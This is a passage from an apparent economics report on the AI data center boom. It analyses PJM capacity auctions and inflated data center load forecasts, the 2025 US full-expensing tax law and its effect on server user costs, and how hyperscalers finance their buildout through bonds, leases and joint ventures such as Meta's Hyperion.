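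Despite record prices, new and expanded plants added only 525 MW in the July auction, down from 774 MW in December. The cap limits what a new plant can earn, and a plant that will run for decades gets a guaranteed price for only one year, so these small additions don't necessarily mean that power companies doubt the AI boom. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) also blames uncertainty about data center demand and about PJM's own rules, which makes investors wait.

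### The data center share

The last column of the table comes from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, which estimates how much smaller the bill would have been without data centers in the forecast. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) puts the total over four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46% of all charges. The share fell from 63% to 38% even though PJM was forecasting more data centers, because growth in their demand could not raise the bill once the price had reached the cap.

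Attribution is also difficult when supply is inflexible. SemiAnalysis rebuilt the model that PJM uses to set its reserve, and *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This estimate and an estimate of the data centers' effect could both be right. When the market is short by a few thousand MW, removing the data centers would lower the price, and correcting the model might too, so the amounts attributed to each cause can add up to more than the whole increase.

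Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction was for data centers that developers had not yet built. By contrast, data center load made up 9% of PJM's wholesale costs in the first part of 2026. The two shares measure different things, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it is in the direction one would expect if the auctions mostly priced forecasts.

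### One year, three shortfalls

PJM has no queue of its own for large customers, so developers apply to utilities, which then ask PJM to raise its demand forecast. Utilities earn a return on the lines and substations they build, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about demand.

PJM tightened the rules for its January 2026 forecast. PJM (2026) assumed that a data center needs at least 36 months to reach full demand and then uses 70% of its final capacity, unless the utility had evidence for a higher figure. For the near-term years, it counted only projects with a firm commitment, such as a signed service or construction agreement. The forecast for summer 2028 fell by 4,414 MW, according to Power Magazine. Weaker economic forecasts and lower expected demand from electric vehicles also contributed. Large loads accounted for 0.7 percentage points of the 1.6% cut to the summer 2026 forecast,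 according to the Altoona Mirror's *Power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026).

In the December auction, PJM bought capacity for a summer 2027 peak of about 164.6 gigawatts (GW). A month later it cut its forecast for that peak to about 160 GW, which would have removed more than half of the shortfall.

In October 2026 PJM asked federal regulators to approve an amended plan for a one-time purchase of power capacity, called the reliability backstop, to fill the gap for 2028/29. Sellers would get contracts of up to 15 years, with prices capped at an average of $555 per MW-day, or about $3 million per MW over 15 years (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026). Each area would pay according to how much its large loads are growing. By early November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy only 630 MW, because utilities had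 lowered their large-load forecasts. The initial target was 6,800 MW (Howland, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026).

| Load forecast | Shortfall for June 2028 to May 2029 |
|---|---|
| PJM's January 2025 forecast | About 11,000 MW |
| PJM's January 2026 forecast, used in the July auction | 6,831 MW |
| Utilities' figures from autumn 2026 | Possibly 630 MW |

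The first figure adds the 4,414 MW back into the forecast and keeps everything else as it was in July. Nothing in the table required a power plant to open or close. The number meant to measure demand for power fell by about 94% in less than two years, while the hyperscalers were raising their capex plans.

Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* had predicted that forecasts might become more conservative once commitments carried real costs. The timing fits that prediction, but stricter reporting rules are another possible cause. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) describes new rules requiring utilities to report each contract's status and ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere. Projects may also have been delayed or lost their permits.

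The new figure is probably too low. Under the old rules a utility paid little for overstating growth, but under the backstop plan an area that reports less growth gets a smaller bill. Utilities likely expect 2028 demand to fall between the two forecasts. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

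### Cheap requests and what happens when they cost more

When a request for power costs almost nothing, a developer should file one for any site it has even a small chance of using. A company that needs one 500 MW site and applies in five places adds 2,500 MW to the queues. It would be willing to use any of the five sites but will use only one. This resembles the double ordering of chips, except that no single supplier sees all the requests, as Nvidia does with chip orders.

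Nobody has good long-run data on how many data center requests lead to a connection. The closest record is for power plants that applied to join the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that, of the US capacity that applied between 2000 and 2019, only about 13% was running by the end of 2024 and more than three quarters had been withdrawn. Data centers could do better, since their owners have more money than most solar developers. PJM now plans to compare its data center forecasts with actual use every May (Boyd 2026, *Data Center Accuracy Report*), but it will take several years to judge its forecasts for 2030.

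Ohio provides better evidence. In July 2025 its regulators approved rules for AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the fast-growing data center market around Columbus. For up to 12 years, new data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less. They must also show that they can afford it. AEP Ohio's pipeline of proposed data centers then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

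In the formula, raising c removes every request whose chance of success is below c/(c + V). If V is $1 million per MW and the new rules put $250,000 per MW at risk, the threshold rises from close to zero to 20%. About 57% of the Ohio pipeline therefore consisted of options that their owners thought worth holding for a small fee but not at the new price. The remaining 13 GW is also uncertain, because developers only had to believe that each project had a better than one-in-five chance of success. If the average chance is 60%, expected demand is about 8 GW.

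Some of the developers who left may have moved serious projects to states without such rules, which would weaken this measurement. To check, one would need to know whether requests in neighboring areas rose at the same time. If every state adopted similar rules at once, developers would have nowhere to move, and the fall in requests would be a cleaner measure. A rule for all of PJM would come fairly close. Its staff have suggested that large customers post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy, Utility Dive reported.

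The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wants to go further. Its *Proposed backstop auction design V3* (2026) would have data centers bring their own new power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction. Joseph Bowring, the firm's president, told Utility Dive that contracts in such an auction should last 15 years. Bowring wants to protect other customers from the cost, but the auction would also produce a demand curve for capacity in the 2040s made of data center companies' own bids, backed by their own money, which the present auction lacks.

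### Local limits as an instrument

Local restrictions on data centers look like a promising instrument for supply, and there are now many. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

An instrument must have a real effect on supply and must affect spending only through supply. A moratorium, a temporary ban on new construction, stops building in the town that adopts it, but companies can build in the next county. If a ban cuts construction in county A by 1,000 MW and developers move 800 MW of it to county B, comparing the two counties gives an effect of 1,800 MW, while the country loses only 200 MW.

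The restrictions fail the second test too. Towns vote on data centers after developers propose them, so the measures appear where companies expect the most demand. An analyst could check this by comparing earlier requests for grid connections in places that later held a vote and places that did not, which very likely differed. The usual remedy is to compare places where a measure narrowly passed with places where it narrowly failed, but the industry has won only one vote, so there are too few failed measures to do this.

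In a July 2026 report cited by Utility Dive, the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that taxes, moratoriums and local opposition could weaken the credit quality of data center projects. If lenders respond by charging more, a moratorium tightens financing as well as supply, and an analyst cannot tell which of the two reduced spending.

Grid delays are a better candidate for an instrument. PJM reports that late transmission upgrades significantly affected how much power several areas can import, including Dominion's area in Virginia. Problems with permits or a contractor have little to do with what Microsoft expects from AI. Some of those lines exist only because of data centers, though, so the instrument should include only projects that PJM approved before the AI boom and measure the delay against the original schedule. The errors that SemiAnalysis describes in PJM's reserve model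 would be even less related to AI expectations, but they are too weak to use. A year's capacity payment is about 1% of what a data center earns under even the cheapest of the computing contracts in the previous section, so companies would hardly notice a mistake in it.

PJM has started to separate demand from supply in its own forecasting. It hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to forecast data center demand for 2027 to 2047. Stover and Patria (2026), in *Charles River Associates review of data center forecast methodology*, list an unconstrained market forecast, the constraints on it, and a separate count of individual projects. The gap between the unconstrained and constrained forecasts estimates how much demand is held back by supply limits, but it is only as reliable as the consultants' assumptions about AI use.

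### Buildings and servers as a horizon test

The split of a company's capital spending between buildings and servers also reflects what it expects in distant years, and it comes from the company's own accounts. Suppose a hyperscaler owns $60 billion of servers, which lose 17% of their value a year, and $40 billion of buildings, which lose 4%. If it expects no growth, it replaces $10.2 billion of servers and $1.6 billion of buildings, so buildings are 14% of its spending. If it wants both to grow by 30% in a year, it spends $28.2 billion on servers and $13.6 billion on buildings, and the buildings' share rises to 33%. Since buildings have to be ready before servers can be installed, the share should rise before server spending speeds up and fall before it slows down.

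At Microsoft, long-lived assets fell from half of capex to about a quarter in the year to September 2026. The fall may be mostly accounting, because the longer assumed life for data centers moved some leases out of capex in the September quarter, as the first section explained. Taken at face value, it would mean that managers expect growth to slow sharply in a couple of years.

Adding leases that have not yet started solves part of the problem, because they count from the day Microsoft signs them, however accountants classify them later. Their total rose by $104 billion between June 2025 and March 2026, or about $35 billion a quarter. If those future payments are spread evenly over 15 years, their present value at a 6% discount rate is about $22 billion a quarter, still more than the $11–17 billion that Microsoft was spending on long-lived assets in its capex. On this wider measure, Microsoft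 was making large commitments that run into the 2030s at least until the spring of 2026. However, some of the leases may be for servers rather than buildings, and the March figure predates the quarter in which the long-lived share fell.

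## The 2025 US tax law on equipment investment

In July 2025, Congress restored a federal tax deduction for nearly all business equipment, which lowered the user cost of servers on a known date. The deduction has much less to do with AI prospects than local restrictions on data centers, which fail as an instrument because towns adopt them where companies most want to build. An analyst can calculate how much extra capital companies should have wanted because of the lower user cost and compare it with the growth in capex.

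### The deduction and what it replaced

A company that buys a server normally deducts the price from its taxable profit over several years. The law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, permanently allows companies to deduct the whole price in the first year. According to an IRS notice, the rule covers property that a company both acquires and starts using after January 19, 2025, so Congress backdated it by more than five months. Equipment that a company had a binding contract to buy by January 19 stays under the old rule.

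The old rule, from the 2017 tax law, allowed the full deduction until the end of 2022 and then cut the first-year share by 20 points a year. A summary by the House Ways and Means Committee, *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Fuels America's Economic Growth* (2025), gives the share as 40% for 2025 and 20% for 2026. The share would have reached zero in 2027.

Compute Law Blog's *Bonus depreciation for AI data center equipment* lists servers, GPUs, networking gear, power distribution units and cooling equipment as eligible for bonus depreciation. The building's shell, which companies write off over 39 years, does not qualify. But an engineering study can move 40–60% of a data center building's cost into shorter-lived categories that do, according to the same blog's *Cost segregation studies for AI data centers*. Equipment used mainly outside the United States is also ineligible.

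### The effect on the user cost

The tax factor in the user cost, (1 − τD)/(1 − τ), comes from a 1967 paper by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson. The law changes it through D, the present value of the deductions. Servers are five-year property, which companies write off over six tax years because the schedule assumes that they buy halfway through the first. At a discount rate of 8%, with the first year's deduction at full value,

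D = 0.20 + 0.32/1.08 + 0.192/1.08² + 0.1152/1.08³ + 0.1152/1.08⁴ + 0.0576/1.08⁵ = 0.876

Under the 20% rule, a company would have deducted a fifth of the price at once and the rest on this schedule, so D would have been 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.876 = 0.901. At a tax rate of 21%, the tax factor is (1 − 0.21 × 0.901)/0.79 = 1.026. The full deduction brings the factor down to 1, so the user cost falls by 2.6%. With a capital share of one third, desired capital rises by about 4%.

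| First-year deduction without the law | Tax factor | Fall in user cost due to the law | Rise in desired capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (2025) | 1.020 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 20% (2026) | 1.026 | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| None (2027 onward) | 1.033 | 3.2% | 5.0% |

A fall of about 0.6 percentage points in the required return would have had the same effect as the 2026 change. At a discount rate of 15%, the required return Wachter and Wachter use, the user cost falls by 4.2% and desired capital rises by 6.7%. That rate seems too high for tax deductions, which a profitable company is almost certain to use. A capital share of two thirds would double the 4% rise.

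Either result is small next to the growth in hyperscalers' capital. Wachter and Wachter's spending series and their assumption of four-year asset lives put the five companies' capital stock at about $900 billion at the end of 2025 and $1,430 billion a year later, an increase of 59%. If the law raised the second figure by 4%, it added about $55 billion of spending, or 15% of the $374 billion increase in yearly capex that they expect in 2026. This estimate is too high because it treats every asset as eligible and assumes that companies made the whole adjustment within a year. About 63% of Microsoft's long-lived assets are in the United States. Applying that share to all five companies lowers the estimate to about $35 billion, and excluding building shells would lower it further.

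The law also does not change Wachter and Wachter's estimate of a 2.7-fold boom. In 2022, the baseline year for the estimate, companies could already deduct the whole price of equipment in the first year, so the tax factor is the same before and after the boom and cancels out, as the required return does. Between 2022 and 2024, the first-year deduction fell from 100% to 60%, but the five companies' capex still rose 46%.

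A Tax Foundation study from August 2026 models the reverse change, a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would deny the deduction to AI data centers. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, estimates that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. It would raise $6.9 billion in 2027, but yearly revenue would turn negative in 2034 because companies would still get the deductions, only later. The estimate assumes that the bill would affect just $65 billion of investment in 2027, so removing the deduction from all AI equipment would have a larger effect. Like the calculation above, the estimate is a model's prediction from the cost of capital and provides no separate evidence of how companies behave.

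### The cash that companies kept

A company that buys $100 billion of servers in 2026 would have deducted $36 billion in the first year under the old rule. Under the new one it deducts all $100 billion, which cuts that year's tax by $13.4 billion. But it can no longer take those deductions in later years, so the present value of the gain is only $2.1 billion, and the user cost includes only this smaller amount. A company that cannot raise money easily may care more about the $13.4 billion, which works like an interest-free loan from the government.

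The amounts that companies disclosed are large, although they measure them differently.

| Company and period | Tax | A year earlier | Latest | Saving from accelerated depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | Current federal tax | $14.1 billion | $2.5 billion | About $12 billion |
| Amazon, 2025 | Federal tax paid | $7.6 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Federal tax paid | $19.9 billion | $13.7 billion | About $3 billion |
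| Meta, 2025 | All income tax paid, first nine months | $8.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $5 billion |

The tax figures come from company filings, namely Microsoft's annual report (2026), Amazon's and Alphabet's *Income Taxes* notes, and Meta's results (2025). The depreciation savings for Microsoft and Amazon are estimates by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a liberal research group, that Groz (2026) reports in *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year*. Quartz took Meta's savings from a filing, and Alphabet's savings are the rise in its deferred tax on property and equipment.

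The savings add up to about $27 billion, or 7% of the $381 billion that the five hyperscalers spent in 2025, although Microsoft's year ended six months later. Only part of this comes from the new law, because companies could already deduct equipment faster than it wore out. For a $100 server bought in 2025, the old rule allowed a first-year deduction of $52. A company that spreads the cost over six years and buys the server halfway through the first would report about $8 of depreciation to shareholders that year. Deducting the full $100 cuts first-year tax by $19 compared with deducting only the reported depreciation, but by $10 compared with the old rule.

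Meta's largest saving came from research spending, which the law also lets companies deduct immediately. Meta then took a $15.93 billion charge because a separate minimum tax on large companies limited how much of its tax savings it could use. This charge makes the October 2025 fall in Meta's shares harder to interpret. *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) explains that Congress wrote an exception for accelerated depreciation into the minimum tax, so the tax does little to weaken the deduction for servers.

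Amazon said the faster deductions are a short-term benefit that does not change the tax it ultimately pays, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout*. Its purchases of property and equipment rose by $50.7 billion in 2025, about ten times the fall in its federal tax payments. Matt Gardner of ITEP told Politico that crediting the tax law for the buildout "doesn't pass the laugh test" (Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*). Gardner is right about most of the spending, but a company with other good reasons to build can still build somewhat more when the tax is lower.

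### How firms responded to earlier deductions

Studies of earlier deductions usually find larger responses than the user cost predicts. In 2017, Eric Zwick and James Mahon used the tax returns of about 120,000 US firms to compare industries that buy long-lived equipment, for which an early deduction is worth more, with industries that buy short-lived equipment. They found that first-year deductions raised eligible investment by 10.4% in 2001–2004 and 16.9% in 2008–2010. Small firms responded 95% more than big ones. Firms responded strongly when the deduction cut their tax bill at once and hardly at all when the benefit would come later, which suggests that they were short of cash or that their managers focused mostly on the current tax bill.

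The first-year deductions of 2008–2010 were about as generous as the 2025 law. At the 35% tax rate of the time, a 50% deduction was worth 2.2 cents per dollar of five-year equipment. The 2025 law's increase from 20% to 100% is worth 2.1 cents. If the hyperscalers responded as strongly as firms did in 2008–2010, they would spend about $65 billion more a year, or 17% of the expected growth in their spending in 2026. They probably respond less, because they are among the largest companies in the world and can sell bonds whenever they need money.

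Other studies also find that taxes affect investment, but their results don't all apply equally here. Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro (2008) found that a temporary deduction strongly raised purchases of the longest-lived equipment, partly because firms bought earlier to qualify. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Zwick studied the 2017 law and found that firms with an average-sized tax cut raised investment by about 20% relative to firms with none. But the law also cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, so its equipment deduction accounts for only part of the effect.

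These comparisons between firms miss any effect on prices. Goolsbee (1998) found that a 10% tax credit for investment raised equipment prices by 3.5–7%, so much of the benefit went to equipment makers. The same could happen with AI chips. While Nvidia is sold out, a deduction that makes hyperscalers want 4% more servers would mostly lengthen the order queue or raise prices.

### Using the law's motive to identify its effect

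Governments often cut taxes because the economy is weak, so comparing tax cuts with later growth mixes the effect of the cut with the effect of that weakness. To separate the two, Christina Romer and David Romer (2010) read presidential speeches and congressional reports to find out why each postwar tax change happened. They kept the changes meant to reduce an inherited deficit or raise long-run growth, and dropped those that responded to the state of the economy. They estimated that a tax increase of 1% of GDP lowered output by almost 3% over the next three years, a much larger effect than they found with broader measures of tax changes. This method, called narrative identification, uses the motive for a policy as evidence that the policy is unrelated to other shocks.

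The 2025 deduction would probably pass the Romers' test. The committee summary presents it as an extension of President Trump's earlier tax policies, and Faler writes that lawmakers did not design it specifically for AI. It is not entirely separate from AI, however, since Quartz reports that Trump promoted accelerated depreciation in a speech on AI policy.

The motive for the tax change does not show when companies learned of it. Trump asked Congress in March 2025 to restore the deduction and backdate it to January, and many managers had probably expected an extension since the November 2024 election. If they put the chance at 75%, the signing in July raised their desired capital by only about 1%. The rest of the response came earlier, and no one can date it. Backdating at least removed the usual reason to postpone purchases while a tax cut is pending.

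The law could also have changed the timing of purchases. AT&T's chief executive said it would lead the company to invest "more rapidly" in its networks, according to *2025 Tax Bill One Pager* (2026) by ACT, an advocacy group that supports the law. But the old rule also gave companies a reason to hurry, because delaying a purchase from December 2025 to January 2026 would have cost them half a cent in tax per dollar of servers. Removing that deadline would tend to move purchases from 2025 into 2026, though half a cent per dollar is unlikely to matter much to a company that has waited a year for its chips.

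The law's effect is hard to isolate, mainly because it applied to every US company at once, which leaves no unaffected American hyperscaler for comparison. Several other things changed in 2025, including tariffs and the plans for Stargate. Telephone companies provide a rough check. Federal tax payments by AT&T and Verizon fell by about half in 2025, partly because of the law, according to Accounting Today's *Trump's tax cut delivers at least $65B windfall to corporations*. But neither company's capital spending has grown nearly as fast as the hyperscalers'.

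### Comparing eligible and ineligible assets

Assets that did not qualify for the deduction can serve as the missing comparison group. Subtracting the change in ineligible spending from the change in eligible spending removes any shock that raised both equally. This does not work for buildings and servers, the obvious pair, because AI does not affect them equally. At Microsoft, an analyst comparing them would count the whole recent shift in spending from buildings to servers as an effect of the tax change, although the deduction should raise the stock of servers by only about 4%.

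Comparing eligible assets with different lives is a better test. Raising the first-year deduction from 20% to 100% lowers the user cost by about 7% for property that companies normally write off over 15 years, such as a data center's roads and fencing, and by 2.6% for servers. Any tax effect should therefore be larger for the longer-lived assets, as House and Shapiro found, but hyperscalers do not publish their spending in enough detail to check this.

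Location gives another comparison, and Microsoft's annual report includes the figures.

| Microsoft's long-lived assets | Growth, year to June 2025 | Growth, year to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 30.5% | +6.9 points |
| Other countries | 23.1% | 23.5% | +0.4 points |

Microsoft's long-lived assets grew at nearly the same rate in the United States and abroad before the law, then growth rose only in the United States. The difference of 6.5 points equals about $15 billion, or 14% of the year's increase in those assets. This probably overstates the tax effect, because the largest AI campuses are in the United States partly because of power, land and customers. Microsoft also assigns assets to the country of the legal entity that controls them, which may not be where the servers are. The first year also includes five months of purchases that the backdated rule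 covered.

The January 2025 cutoff could help to isolate the cash effect. Companies that signed server contracts in early January did not know that the date would matter. On a $10 billion contract for equipment that arrived later in 2025, a company that signed just after the cutoff saved about $1 billion more tax in the first year than one that signed just before it. The difference was mostly luck, and it changed the companies' cash without changing the cost of their next server. If the companies that signed after the cutoff went on to invest more, cash mattered. The test would need contract dates from many companies. Tax returns do not show those dates, and the companies' public accounts do not show how much of the saving relates to AI. Senate Democrats asked Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft for that amount in September 2026, according to *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google,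 Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026).

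## Bonds, leases and supplier finance

The hyperscalers' tax savings equaled about 7% of their capex in 2025, and since then their spending has grown faster than the cash their businesses bring in. Bond investors, landlords and chip makers have supplied much of the difference. Easy funding may be one reason the companies build so much, in which case part of the boom is a financing shock. Or they may have decided to build for other reasons and then sought funding. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) argues that credit may determine the pace of the boom. Brill heads North American investment-grade credit at Invesco, a fund manager that buys this kind of debt.

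### Capex rose before borrowing did

The five hyperscalers' bond sales averaged $28 billion a year between 2020 and 2024, according to Stefan Hepp's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, published by Chicago Booth. The Bank of England expects more than $305 billion in 2026, Morningstar reports in *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The capex figures below are from Wachter and Wachter.

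| Year | Capex | Bonds sold | Bonds as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226 billion | $28 billion (2020–2024 average) | 12% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | About $120 billion | 31% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | Over $305 billion | 40% |

The shares are rough because some new bonds replace old ones that fall due. Even so, the increase in bond sales in 2026 is about half the increase in capex.

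Between 2022 and 2024, capex rose 46% while the companies borrowed little. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, as summarized in Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), also finds that strong cash flow limited the hyperscalers' need for debt until this year. This order suggests that the spending led to the borrowing. The evidence is not conclusive, because companies with excellent credit ratings know they can borrow later, which may have encouraged them to spend more from the start.

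### The price and quantity test for credit

Credit has a price and a quantity, as GPU rental does. The price is the credit spread, and the quantity is the amount of bonds companies sell. Lenders supply the credit and companies buy it.

| Bond sales | Spreads | Which change was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Lenders became more willing to lend |
| Up | Up | Companies needed more money |
| Down | Up | Lenders pulled back |
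| Down | Down | Companies needed less money |

As with GPU prices, the signs identify only the larger change. A company can also need more money for many reasons, including higher expected returns, strong current demand, expensive memory, a race with rivals or a weak quarter in its main business. The test can detect a financing shock, but it cannot distinguish an expectation shock from other reasons to borrow.

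Cheaper credit could explain only a limited part of the growth in AI companies' capital. Their bonds paid a spread of about 1.15 percentage points in September 2026. If that spread fell to zero and the companies paid for everything with debt, the cost of holding a data-center building would fall from 14 cents on the dollar to 12.85 cents, and the amount of building space the companies want would rise by about 14%. Servers cost 27 cents on the dollar to hold, so the increase for them would be about 7%. Wachter and Wachter's figures imply that the five companies' capital grows 59% in 2026 alone.

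This calculation assumes a company can always borrow if it pays enough interest. That is roughly true of Alphabet, but a young cloud company may find no lender at any interest rate. Whether it builds at all then depends on changes in lenders' willingness to lend.

### The excess bond premium

Spreads also rise when lenders become more worried that a borrower will default, even if the supply of credit hasn't changed. In a 2012 paper, Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek separated the two effects using 1973–2010 prices of individual bonds issued by about 1,100 US companies.

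They began by comparing each bond with an imaginary government bond that makes the same payments on the same dates, so that differences in maturity would not distort the spread. Then they estimated

log of spread = constant + b·(distance to default) + c·(features of the bond) + error

Distance to default is the value of a company's assets minus its debts, divided by how much the asset value typically moves in a year. A company with assets of $100 billion, debts of $10 billion and typical yearly movements of $30 billion has a distance to default of 3. With debts of $50 billion, its distance would be about 1.7 and its predicted spread would be higher. The equation also uses bond features including age, size, coupon and rating. The excess bond premium is the average actual spread minus the average predicted spread.

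Gilchrist and Zakrajšek found that the excess bond premium accounts for much of the power of credit spreads to predict recessions. Investment and output fell after the premium rose unexpectedly by about 0.2 percentage points. They interpret such a rise as a fall in the financial sector's willingness to bear risk, which is a financing shock as defined here.

For the largest hyperscalers, default risk explains almost none of the spread. If lenders put the chance of default at 0.1% a year and expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, they would need only 0.06 percentage points of extra yield to break even. Investors ask for more than that on every corporate bond, partly because corporate bonds are harder to sell quickly than government bonds, so it is more useful to compare a hyperscaler's spread with the spreads of companies that are about as safe.

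### Hyperscaler bonds in 2025 and 2026

Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and received a record $125 billion of orders, according to Connect CRE. That autumn, Alphabet sold $25 billion, Oracle sold $18 billion, and Amazon was marketing $12 billion. Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* argues that low spreads were attracting issuers. If so, lenders' appetite was one cause of the borrowing.

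Order books exaggerate investors' appetite for bonds. An investor who expects to receive a quarter of the bonds requested has a reason to request four times as many, much as chip buyers do in a shortage. The price of insurance against default rose along with bond sales in 2025, even though that was the year when investors seemed most enthusiastic. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reports that the price rose most for the hyperscalers with lower credit ratings, and attributes this to both the volume of borrowing and uncertainty about what the projects will earn.

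By September 2026 bond buyers were demanding higher spreads from AI-related issuers than from investment-grade companies overall. *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters report published by KSL, gives an average spread of 1.15 percentage points for AI-related issuers and 0.78 for all investment-grade companies. Alphabet had to offer a large price concession to complete a sale in August, while the insurance broker Aon later received $65 billion of orders for $13.5 billion of bonds. Portfolio managers told Reuters they were worried about how much more debt was coming, not about default at the hyperscalers, and some were close to their institutions' limits on lending to a single company.

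If lenders in general had become more willing to lend, spreads would have fallen for AI companies too, and if they had pulled back, other borrowers such as Aon would have struggled to raise money. Bond sales by hyperscalers more than doubled while their spreads stayed wide, so by the price and quantity test, the companies' need for money changed more than lenders' willingness to lend. Financing probably slowed the buildout slightly in 2026, because the gap of 0.37 points adds about 2.6% to the yearly cost of a building, which would reduce the number of buildings companies want by about 4%.

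The gap is only a rough estimate of an excess premium for AI. It is too small if the AI issuers are safer than the average company, as Alphabet and Microsoft are, and too large if they sell longer-maturity bonds or if the AI average includes risky data-center operators. Gilchrist and Zakrajšek attribute a rise in the premium to lenders becoming less willing to take risk. Here, lenders may be as willing as before, but one group is borrowing so much that each additional bond needs a higher yield.

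Forecasts suggest the pressure will continue. Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than its estimate for 2026. That implies about $260 billion for 2026, less than the Bank of England's figure. Wider measures give higher totals. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) compares one market estimate with the Federal Reserve's count of $680 billion by October, which includes public deals and some private ones. The Federal Reserve puts this borrowing at about 31% of bond sales by investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023.

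Oracle has the weakest credit rating of the five companies, and its capex has grown fastest since 2022. Eufinger and Sakasai also stress in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* that the risk varies across the companies. Because more debt shortens Oracle's distance to default, Gilchrist and Zakrajšek's equation would predict a wider spread for it, and only the difference between the actual and predicted spread would count as excess premium. Averaging Oracle's spread with Alphabet's would confuse fear of default with lenders' reduced willingness to lend.

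### What lenders and shareholders can reveal

Good news about AI helps a company's lenders less than its shareholders, and the gap depends on how much the company owes. Suppose a company's assets will be worth $200 billion if AI succeeds and $60 billion if it fails. The table compares the effect of raising the chance of success from 30% to 60% when the company owes $10 billion and when it owes $90 billion, ignoring interest.

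| Expected value of the claim | Owes $10 billion: shares | Owes $10 billion: debt | Owes $90 billion: shares | Owes $90 billion: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of success | $92 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion | $69 billion |
| 60% chance of success | $134 billion | $10 billion | $66 billion | $78 billion |
| Change | +46% | 0 | +100% | +13% |

The first company's lenders are repaid either way, so its spread is the same whether investors are gloomy or hopeful about AI. A low spread on Alphabet's or Microsoft's bonds is therefore evidence that the company would survive a failure, but almost no evidence of how likely a failure is. In Hepp's stress test, a severe loss of confidence would cost the owners of AI-linked shares $10–14 trillion, while lenders would eventually lose $60–140 billion, roughly 1% as much.

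Alphabet's results set off a fall in technology shares on July 23, 2026, and Meta's shares dropped 10% after its report six days later. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026) finds that credit spreads barely reacted, and describes this as reasonable for companies so unlikely to default. Oracle was the exception, and its spreads were already higher than its peers'.

MSCI also found that, for every hyperscaler except Apple, which it includes in the group, spreads had begun to rise on days when shares fell and fall on days when shares rose. This pattern is unusual among the safest borrowers, though common among risky ones. MSCI suggests that investors in both markets were watching AI spending closely.

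Another possible cause is news of higher spending. Shares fall if shareholders think the money will earn too little, and the spread rises if bond investors expect the company to borrow it. A stronger strategic motive or higher component prices would produce this combination. But the change began on July 21, only nine days before MSCI published, and the companies' shares tend to move together, so the finding is based on little more than one episode.

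A company that puts up a data-center building when investors require an 11% return must expect it to earn at least 15 cents a year per dollar invested, compared with 14 cents when they require 10%. Borrowing more at a higher rate is therefore stronger evidence that managers expect high earnings than borrowing more at a lower rate, unless the company is building mainly to keep up with rivals. Investors may not share the managers' expectations, though, and may be demanding 11% because they doubt the project.

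A company can also have low credit spreads while investors require high returns on its shares. If it has little debt, its lenders are safe and its shareholders bear nearly all the risk that AI disappoints.

Credit spreads should carry more information about expectations for AI at heavily indebted companies that own little besides data centers. In practice, a stronger company often guarantees their debts, which removes this information because the spreads then reflect the guarantor's credit risk.

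### Meta's Hyperion data center

Hyperion, a campus of about 2 gigawatts that Meta is to occupy, shows how a hyperscaler can commit to a project this large without much of it entering its capex. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) describes how Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 at a yield of 6.58%.

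| Role | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Owner | Blue Owl (80%) and Meta (20%) |
| Borrower | Beignet, with about 90% of the $30 billion cost in debt |
| Tenant | Meta alone, on five successive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049 |
| Guarantor | Meta, if it leaves before 2049 |

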